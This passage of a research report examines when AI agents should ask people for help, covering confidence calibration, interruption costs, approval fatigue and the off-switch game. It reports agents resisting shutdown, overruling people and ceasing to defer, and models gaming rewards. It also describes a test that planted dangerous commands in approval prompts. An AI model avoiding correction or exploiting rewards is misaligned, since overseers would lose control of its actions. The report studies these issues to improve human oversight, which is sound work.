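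Models released later in 2026 vary widely in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions from evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' forecasts of their success on command-line tasks, made from the task description, with their actual success rates. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell.

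More evidence about a task helps some agents judge their chances of success. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents and found that they first expected near-complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the real outcome. Their judgements after finishing were more accurate than those before starting, but still generally too high. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that overconfidence grows late in a run, because an agent can lower its forecast throughout a long run while the success rate among runs that last that long falls faster.

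*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that when six frontier models judged a writer's age, the stated confidence of five of them did not predict whether they were right. The models also differed reliably in their average stated confidence, so a threshold copied from one model to another would mostly reflect that difference.

### What training does to confidence

Reinforcement learning probably causes some of this overconfidence. Developers commonly give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this encourages guessing, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with automatically checked answers improves reasoning but makes models too confident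 in their wrong answers.

One remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, the model earns most by stating *q* = *p*, and its expected reward is then *p*². A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it says 30%, and loses 0.27 if it says 90%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model still benefits from finding better answers.

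Other proper scoring rules can break that link. With log loss in place of the squared term, an honest answer at 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores zero, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the Brier score, whose penalty cannot exceed one point.

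The formula shows that an ideal model would be both accurate and calibrated, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals push the model's parameters in conflicting directions, so their method separates them. On mathematics and programming, it was as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning and better calibrated than every other method they compared.

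These methods score one answer at a time. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extended them to whole tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent attempted each ALFWorld chore six times and stated its confidence at every step. Hathidara then trained the agent by scoring each stated confidence against the final outcome of the attempt. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many chores as it had before training.

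The trained agent's confidence mostly reflected which chores it would fail, even at the first step. It was much less useful for distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones at the same chore. It would therefore help more with deciding whether the agent should start a chore alone than with noticing that a chore has gone wrong. It could also show which kinds of chore need human demonstrations, if demonstrations would help with them.

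Hathidara's tests on recorded runs show that a forecast can easily look better than it is. Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in a text adventure and from 0.46 to 0.85 in online shopping. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 respectively, beating the trained agent in the first two. Training also made token probabilities, which take no extra computation to obtain, less useful. Before training, they predicted success better than stated confidence did. Afterwards the agent gave its words much higher probabilities, including on steps that led to failure, and in the text adventure and online shopping these probabilities predicted success worse than chance.

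Training can also reward a model for judging its abilities consistently, even when it is wrong. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had small models invent tasks and judge eight times whether they could do each one, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict every time. On an outside test of recognising unanswerable questions, one model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56% to 63%. But a model that wrongly judged a task feasible all eight times would also earn the full reward. The models also exploited the reward by inventing tasks so easy or so plainly impossible that the verdict was obvious, and the researchers had to filter these out.

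### Whether stepping in would change the outcome

As the payment through an offline bank showed, even a perfect forecast of failure doesn't settle whether to ask for help. The intervention advantage, which Lin and colleagues recommend estimating instead, comes from *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026):

intervention advantage = expected result if someone steps in now − expected result if the agent continues.

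Both results include costs. Ordinary records can't supply this number because they contain only one of the two outcomes. Zhang and colleagues therefore used environments they could rewind.

1. They replayed a recorded run up to a chosen point.
2. From that point they tried each option: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and giving up.
3. They recorded how well each option turned out after costs.
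4. They trained a model to predict these results from what was visible at the chosen point.

In ALFWorld, when a standard predictor gave a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating an agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions based on it.

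A predictor trained to estimate how well things would go after a handover led to better choices than one trained to predict whether the agent would fail, even though both used the same inputs and the same type of model. The average shortfall from the best available choice was 0.09, compared with 0.51 for the failure predictor. In a live test on 300 new chores, GPT-5.4 took over when asked. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the time, and 45% of chores succeeded. A controller based on predicted failure handed over 48% of the time, and 37% succeeded.

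The gains were small on mathematics and trivia questions, where the intervention was the same model checking its answer again. No one has shown that the method works with human helpers, and a shop can't rewind a real payment to see what would have happened otherwise. The result still matters for choosing between designs, because a signal trained to predict whether an expert could rescue a run won't necessarily identify the cases that would teach the agent most.

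Interrupting an agent can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied a language model that interrupts an agent with criticism. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 jobs out of 100. If interrupting every job rescued a fifth of the failures and spoiled a tenth of the successes, it would save four jobs and lose eight. Even under favourable conditions, an ideal critic in the study raised the success rate by only about one to three percentage points. A person who supplies missing information may help more than a critic does, and a developer can run a small trial to find out.

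### Checking a signal on the cases it chose

When an assistant's confidence determines which of its decisions get labeled, the labels don't show whether that confidence is accurate for the other decisions. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 refund requests. It is 60% confident in its decisions on 200 of them, which it sends to the manager, and 99% confident on the other 800, which it doesn't send. The manager finds that the assistant's proposed decision was right on 120 of the 200, or exactly 60%, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated. But the assistant may be right on only 720 of the other 800. It would then have made 80 mistakes, when its confidence implied eight, and the manager would not have reviewed any of them.

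The remedy is to label some cases at random, as ASKDAGGER does with robots. If the manager also reviews 100 of the 800, about ten will be wrong instead of the expected one. Each of these randomly chosen cases represents eight, so the correct estimate is 80 + (10 × 8) = 160 mistakes in 1,000, or 16%. Simply combining the two groups would give 90 mistakes in 300 cases, or 30%, which is too high. In general, each labelled case should be weighted by one divided by its chance of being labelled, which works only if every case had some chance.

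Random checks require many reviews when the assistant's reported certainty is very high. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, the manager would have to review about 300 random cases and find no mistakes. The developer also has to keep these cases out of the training data, or they will no longer be a fair test of the retrained assistant.

Vasilyev and colleagues propose using one estimate of expected loss for both labelling and deferral. If the system kept learning its losses only from cases where it already predicted a large one, it would get no evidence that some of its low estimates were wrong.

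Check-ins also hide information because the manager's help changes the outcome. If a task succeeds after a check-in, we can't tell whether the agent would have failed alone. Lin and colleagues advise switching the check-in trigger off during evaluation or correcting for the cases it selects. Switching it off is reasonable in a simulation but not with real payments. The assistant can instead record its intended action before seeing the manager's answer, which at least shows whether that action was right.

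### Choosing the action with the highest rating

The second trap arises when an agent uses the same estimates to choose an action and to decide whether to ask about it. Suppose the agent considers three ways to settle a dispute, and each really has a 70% chance of working. The agent rates each one at either 55% or 85%, with equal probability, so its ratings are right on average.

The assistant picks the option with the highest rating. At least one of the three is rated 85% in seven cases out of eight, so the average rating of the chosen option is (7/8 × 85%) + (1/8 × 55%), or about 81%. The chosen option still works only 70% of the time. If the assistant has to ask whenever its confidence is below 80%, it will ask in one dispute out of eight. Considering more options would make it ask less often without making it more likely to succeed. With ten options, it would ask in about one dispute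 out of a thousand, and its chance of success would still be 70%.

Developers should therefore check calibration on the actions an agent chooses, because ratings that are right on average over all its options can be too high for the chosen ones. If a second estimator also rated the chosen action, and its errors were independent of the first one's, its rating would average 70%. This supports using separate estimators, but independent errors are hard to get. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any code was written, all three made the same prediction for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

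Training against a reward model exploits its errors in a similar way, so *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a reward has to stay calibrated as the model being trained changes.

The closest real example comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. Removing problems that were badly stated or already solved left 87. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%, with computer-checked proofs. Because the model gave no estimates for problems it left off the list, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from choosing problems with high estimates and how much from general overconfidence. Khaitan and colleagues found that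 the model often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof.

Its estimates were still useful for ranking. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to start with those it rated highest. But an agent told to ask for help whenever its chance of success was below 50% would not have asked about any of the 87, and would have failed on 78 of them.

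## What it costs to interrupt people

Every rule for checking in compares the value of an answer with the cost of asking. The examples so far have used a cost of £2 a question, but the real cost depends on who gets the question, what they are doing and how many questions they have already answered. An agent can't work out any of this from its uncertainty about a case.

Training labels are easier to price than check-ins. Suppose the shop pays someone £12 an hour to label old refund requests, and each takes three minutes. A label then costs 60p, and 500 cost £300, whichever requests the assistant picked. The worker can label them on a quiet afternoon, stop when tired and leave a confusing one for later, and the shop can pay a second person to check the answers. A check-in interrupts a manager who is busy with something else, at a moment the agent chose, and the agent's task may stop until the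 manager answers. A full estimate of its effects would include the time to read and answer the question, any disruption to the manager's own work, the delay to the task, and whether the manager answers later questions less carefully.

### How interruptions affect people

How people feel about an interruption depends partly on when it comes. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They treated the boundaries that most people agreed on as the best moments to interrupt, and points in the middle of a step as the worst. Another 16 people then corrected documents, summarised videos and searched for publications. During most tasks, a window filled the screen at a good, bad or random moment, and they had to choose a headline for the news story it showed.

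Annoyance was 56% higher when interruptions came at the worst moments than at the best. The paper's introduction calls this a 56% reduction, but moving from the worst moments to the best reduces annoyance by 36%. People also felt less frustrated and less hurried when the interruption came at a good moment. Interruptions at random moments were 43% more annoying on average than those at the best moments, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people went back to them. Some of the annoyance may be specific to the experiment, because the interruption at the worst moment in the video task hid the film while it was still playing.

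Interruptions can also cause stress without slowing people down. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German students, play a personnel manager answering emails. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Not counting time spent on the questions, people took 22.8 minutes without interruptions, 20.3 when the questions were about personnel matters and 20.6 when they were about other topics. They made about the same number of errors in every round, and wrote slightly shorter emails when interrupted. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort.

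Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. A shop that measured only the manager's output could therefore conclude that check-ins did no harm. The experiment lasted about an hour and a half, so it can't show whether people would adapt or wear out over months. The full title of a 2010 working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, gives the opposite result, that interruptions slow people down without changing their stress, sense of pressure or flow. Neither pattern is safe to assume for every kind of work.

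In a study separate from the 2008 experiment, Mark's team followed 36 office workers for three days. Mark told Gallup in an interview that the workers returned to 82% of interrupted tasks on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and did about two other tasks in between. That average measures time away from a task, but it is popularly cited as the time people need to regain their focus. UC Irvine, Mark's own university, repeats this claim on its website in a summary of a *Forbes* article. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) calls the evidence for the claim flimsy, but wrongly traces it to the 2008 paper, which doesn't contain the figure.

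The mistake could make the assistant check in too rarely. At £30 an hour, 23 minutes of a manager's time is worth £11.50. If the assistant used that as the cost of every question, it would guess which product to put in the newsletter instead of asking, even though the answer is worth £5 and asking costs £2.

### Putting a price on the moment

Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research built software that estimates the cost of an interruption as it changes through the day. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, describe a system that uses keyboard and mouse activity, the calendar, a camera and a microphone to estimate what the user is doing. Users say how much they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each situation. The system then calculates

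expected cost of interruption = Σ *p*(situation, given the evidence) × cost of interrupting in that situation.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the manager is sorting email and would pay £1 to avoid a question, a 30% chance that she is concentrating and would pay £4, and a 10% chance that she is in a meeting and would pay £10. The expected cost of interrupting her is £0.60 + £1.20 + £1.00 = £2.80. The newsletter question is worth more than that, so the assistant should ask it, but it shouldn't ask a question worth only £2. Horvitz and Apacible's models also forecast how long it will be until the user is easier to interrupt. If the manager will be sorting email in ten minutes, waiting reduces the cost of interrupting her to £1, so the assistant should hold its question if the delay costs less than the £1.80 saved.

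The models also need training labels. One model in the paper was trained on five hours of one person's work, which that person had to label by watching a video of it. Horvitz's later program, BusyBody, intermittently asks users how interruptible they are during a training phase (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, *BusyBody*). Each of those questions interrupts someone's work, just as a check-in does, so a team can't assume that every training label can be collected with little disruption.

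These calculations base the burden of each interruption on the person's situation at the time. They leave out how a long series of questions affects the quality of the answers.

### Approval fatigue

Until recently, Claude Code asked by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By Anthropic's count, users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they didn't approve everything out of habit, though plans may also contain more to object to than single commands do.

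Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up with no check-ins at all.

Anthropic also studied whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a separate classifier judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

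The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly, and Anthropic doesn't report assigning session lengths at random. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers may do better on code they care about. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this trial.

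Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval each time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Nobody has yet shown whether users examine the remaining questions more carefully.

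### How more questions can reduce safety

The value-of-information formula treats each question separately, with a fixed penalty for asking and a fixed chance of a correct answer. Approval fatigue breaks both assumptions, because one more question can make the manager slower and less careful with all the others.

Let *r*ₙ be the share of mistakes the manager catches when the assistant asks *n* questions a day. Let *S* be the total expected loss on the cases it already asks about, ℓ the expected loss on one more case, and *c* the extra cost in the manager's time and stress. Then

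value of one more question = *r*ₙ₊₁ × ℓ − (*r*ₙ − *r*ₙ₊₁) × *S* − *c*.

The first term is the benefit of checking the new case, and the second is the harm from checking all the other cases less carefully. If questions become more tiring as they accumulate, *c* also grows with *n*.

Suppose the assistant makes 110 payments a day, and each wrong one loses £2,000. Ten are doubtful, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The other 100 are routine, each with a 0.2% chance. On average, the assistant will get 1.2 payments wrong a day, one doubtful and 0.2 routine. The manager would catch 95% of mistakes when fresh, but each question that day lowers the rate by half a percentage point, to 90% after ten questions and 40% after 110.

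| Policy | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that go through | Loss from mistakes | Cost of asking at £2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 1.20 | £2,400 | £0 |
| Ask about the ten doubtful payments | 0.90 | 0.30 | £600 | £20 |
| Ask about all 110 | 0.48 | 0.72 | £1,440 | £220 |

Asking about every payment more than doubles the loss from mistakes compared with asking only about the ten doubtful ones. An eleventh question, about a routine payment, lowers the manager's catch rate from 90% to 89.5%. The ten doubtful payments carry an expected loss of £2,000 between them, so the lower rate adds £10 to the loss from mistakes. The question saves £3.58 of the routine payment's £4 expected loss, which is more than the £2 it costs to ask, but after the extra £10 it loses £8.42 overall.

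Once the assistant is already asking about the ten doubtful payments, another question is worth asking only if the expected loss on that payment is more than about £13. Under the ordinary formula, the limit would be about £2. The fall in the catch rate in this example is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real one. If the rate stayed above 75% at 110 questions, asking about everything would catch more mistakes, though the saving might not cover the manager's time.

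### Careless answers as training data

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that routine approval does longer-lasting damage. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who watch a system work lose practice at the task and follow the system's current state less closely. This leaves them least prepared to step in when something unusual happens, which is when a check-in is most valuable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues review studies of automation and AI tools, many of them recent, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how fast people who review agents' work lose skill.

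They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. The developer trains on that approval as a success, so the agent learns to produce plans that get approved quickly. The loop is a hypothesis, but it shows a risk of using check-in answers as training labels. In the payment example, a manager who is asked about only the ten doubtful payments would wrongly approve 0.1 of them a day, compared with 0.6 if asked about all 110. If the assistant learned from those approvals, 1% of its labels on the hardest cases would be wrong in the first case and 6% in the second. A team that buys labels separately, from people who can take breaks, avoids this problem.

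Asking less often reduces fatigue, but it also gives people less practice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose several measures besides fewer questions.

- The agent finishes a unit of work and presents related changes together for one review.
- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't sway them.
- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement first.
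- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The organisation plants known errors among the agent's proposals to see whether reviewers catch them.

Planted errors give a direct estimate of *r*. If the manager catches 12 out of 20, *r* is probably nearer 60% than 90%, and the assistant should adjust its trigger. But each planted error is another question for the manager, so the test uses up some of the manager's attention. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such monitoring to surveil their staff.

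*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise concludes that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and lists batch review as one option.

### Giving an agent a budget of questions

A developer can also cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested caps of one, two and three questions per task and proposed a way to measure what each question costs the user. A question costs one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking:

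attention cost of a session = Σ (1 + reading effort + avoidability).

A language model scores the two surcharges. For example, asking someone to confirm their only order is avoidable because the agent can look it up, but the agent has to ask whether they would accept a replacement, since only they can decide that.

Two professional annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the judgements that weren't ties, they rated the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring. Avoidability accounted for almost all of this agreement, since it matched the annotators' judgements 74% of the time without the reading score. The annotators read transcripts of simulated conversations, so the study measures how tiring the questions looked to an observer. The formula also scores the tenth question in the same way as the first, so it doesn't capture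 fatigue.

The main experiment covered eight language models and four kinds of customer service, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. With no cap on questions, the agents asked 2.8 per task and scored 49.4 points out of 100.

| Cap on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
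| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the capped agents kept 86% to 94% of the uncapped score. Those percentages understate the loss from the caps, since agents that never asked would score about 35. The last column better shows what users lose. Even so, the questions beyond the third added only about half as much to the score per unit of attention as the average question.

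Telling the models to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%, and a filter based on Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method didn't reduce it at all. When three GPT models used the filter under the same cap, they chose less valuable questions and scored 4.6 points lower at equal attention cost. This is a reason for caution when putting the formula into practice, but the filter estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs. That is closer to the entropy rule that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found wasteful than to the expected improvement in the outcome.

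Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss in score. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. The same check without the record made the choice of questions worse.

The models differed greatly in how well they used people's attention. On telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A single cap for every agent therefore wastes the skill of the better ones. Given the weight Zhang and colleagues put on people's attention, their results support two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the rest.

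A cap can also block an important question. If the assistant used all its questions on the newsletter and the date format, it would have to guess which Harris to pay. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the business's own rules required, and a shop could do the same for large payments.

### Several agents and one manager

One person may now supervise many agents, so a question from one agent can delay the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search old records for that information or do other work. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

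An agent may do better to ask sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose each period of delay, each question sent and each answer given carries a penalty of one unit, and each search a penalty of 0.1. The first search has a 50% chance of finding the information, and further searches are pointless. The manager is free half the time. An agent that asks first will search if the manager is busy, and will withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

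| Other work left | Average cost if it searches first | Average cost if it asks first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search before asking the manager. If it has a period of other work left, it should ask at once and work while the manager answers, because searching would use time it needs for that work. The chance that the manager has to answer a question is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second, although the agent is equally uncertain in both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses people's attention.

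They also prove that no score calculated from each task separately can always put questions for the manager in the best order. Suppose task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing information itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If those are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. Now add a third task, C, which only the manager can resolve. The manager should then answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. An agent therefore can't tell from its own uncertainty alone, however well it measures it, whether its question should go first.

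Wang and colleagues' solution adds a penalty for the delay that the tasks in each pair cause each other. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. That was 18% lower than the average cost of a rule that always asks about the most urgent task, but only 1.1% lower than that of a rule that planned each task well and ignored the queue. The advantage over the rule that ignored the queue grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so coordination becomes more useful as one person supervises more agents. The model assumes that the manager's answers are always right and that agents never act on a guess.

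### Experts with a queue

In the last design, each request to a person is both a check-in and a label query. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers each incoming question or sends it to a queue of human experts. The system can observe the model's confidence, but it must learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It learns this only from the questions it sends to the queue, after an expert has handled them.

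If the accuracy at each level were known, the system should send a case when

cost of an error × chance of an error > cost of the expert's time + cost of making the queue longer.

The last term grows with the queue, so the system should become less willing to ask as cases pile up, even if the model's confidence stays the same. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for an expert's review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finished a case in 35% of rounds. With those figures, the system should never send an expert a case that the model has more than a 69% chance of getting right, even when the queue is empty. In the final round with five cases already in the queue, that limit falls to about 27%.

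The need for labels, however, is a reason to ask more often, because the system can't detect mistakes at a confidence level once it stops sending those cases to people. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy consistent with the answers so far. This estimate probably understates accuracy at levels with few labels, so the system sends more of those cases and collects the missing labels sooner. As labels arrive, the estimate approaches the true accuracy and the system stops asking these extra questions. One trigger can then serve both purposes, provided it accounts for the queue as well as the uncertainty.

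The method's advantage depended on how informative the model's confidence was. The researchers measured confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On two sets of mathematics problems, treating that share as the true chance of being right worked about as well as learning from the experts. On medical exam questions, the share was misleading. Even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time, and a smaller model 68%. Treating the share as the true chance there led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning method. The experts in these experiments were always right, however many cases were waiting. If real experts became less careful as the queue grew, the system should send them even fewer cases, and fewer of their labels would be reliable.

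## Reasons to check in that uncertainty does not capture

Every trigger so far starts from an estimate of the agent's uncertainty, even if it also accounts for the stakes or the manager's time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known argument for basing deference on uncertainty. It concerns agents that people may need to switch off, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that asks before it acts.

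### The off-switch game

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do it if somebody switches the robot off. An agent with a fixed goal may therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the agent the goal of doing what a person wants, but leave it unsure what that is.

Suppose the shop's assistant is considering cancelling a standing order for ribbon. It estimates an 80% chance that cancelling will save the shop £10 and a 20% chance that it will cost the shop £30, because the manager may be planning a promotion. The manager knows whether a promotion is planned.

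- If the assistant cancels the order at once, the expected gain is 0.8 × £10 − 0.2 × £30 = £2.
- If it drops the idea, the gain is zero.
- If it proposes the cancellation and leaves the decision to the manager, she approves only if cancelling would help. The expected gain is 0.8 × £10 = £8.

In general, let *U* be what the action is worth to the person. Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of *U*. Deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average after replacing every loss with zero, so deferring is never worth less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is strictly better than both acting and not acting whenever the agent gives some chance to the action being good and some to its being bad. The £6 gain from asking is the 20% chance of a mistake times its £30 cost, which is the value-of-information rule again.

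The proof holds only if the manager's choice depends on whether the action is good. If she approved and rejected proposals at random, the assistant would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. With a 99% chance of saving £10 and a 1% chance of losing £30, acting is worth £9.60 on average and deferring is worth £9.90. The assistant should still defer if asking is free, as it is in the game. If asking costs £1, it should cancel the order without asking.

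In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave show that small changes to the game can stop the agent deferring to the person. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an agent learns what a person wants by working with them, and a corrigible agent is one that accepts correction.) They consider a person who finds giving feedback a burden, a person who makes mistakes, and a game that repeats. They also suggest that the agents may stay close enough to deferring to prevent the worst outcomes. For instance, if the 1% chance in the ribbon example were of losing £500, asking would be worth £5, so even the confident assistant would pay £1 to ask, provided it recognised that 1% chance.

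### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the manager gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not the cancellation is a good idea. For the assistant that is 80% sure, deferring is now worth

0.8 × £10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × £30 × ε = £8 − £14ε.

Deferring is better than acting at once if the manager is wrong less than 43% of the time. For the assistant that is 99% sure, deferring is worth £9.90 − £10.20ε, so the manager must be wrong less than 2.9% of the time. A tired manager could easily be wrong more often than that.

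Sometimes an agent should overrule the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also show that if an agent is certain what a person wants, it has no reason to defer to that person when they might choose wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for an agent that estimates the person's preferences from their signals. If the person's rationality is limited, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

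*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to end deference. The agent still values information and would willingly listen to the person's answer, but it would then do what it had planned anyway. Similarly, the opinion of the colleague with the unreliable memory about the Harris payment could do no harm until the assistant had to follow it. A check-in is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent may disregard the answer.

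Even listening to an answer isn't always worthwhile. Neth points out that an agent can rationally turn down free information if it isn't certain it will interpret the answer correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can also rationally refuse, because the answer might mislead it. Updating beliefs exactly is too hard to compute in general, so real agents can at best approximate it.

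Neth's more serious worry is that, once people can make mistakes, an agent with bad initial beliefs may conclude that the person is the one who is wrong. This undermines an apparent advantage of the off-switch game, that designers don't have to specify human preferences exactly because the agent defers whenever it is unsure. In an example Neth borrows from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers, an agent plans to stop climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange. If the agent is confident enough in the plan and expects some human error, it goes ahead without asking.

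Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences from those orders can do better than one that always obeys. In simulations, robots obeyed less as they learned more, until they followed only the orders that were right. This is good behaviour if the robot's model of the person is accurate, but such models will almost certainly contain errors, so Milli and colleagues recommend designs that err on the side of obedience for now.

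### An agent that has finished learning

Critics object that an agent that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised it against the research programme of Russell's centre at Berkeley. The argument has five steps.

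1. The agent is unsure which of several goals people really have.
2. What people do is evidence about this, including an attempt to switch the agent off.
3. The agent can also gather evidence by watching people while it keeps running.
4. Once it has learned all it can, an order to stop tells it nothing new. It averages over any doubt that remains and behaves like an agent with a fixed goal.
5. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can later act on what it learns.

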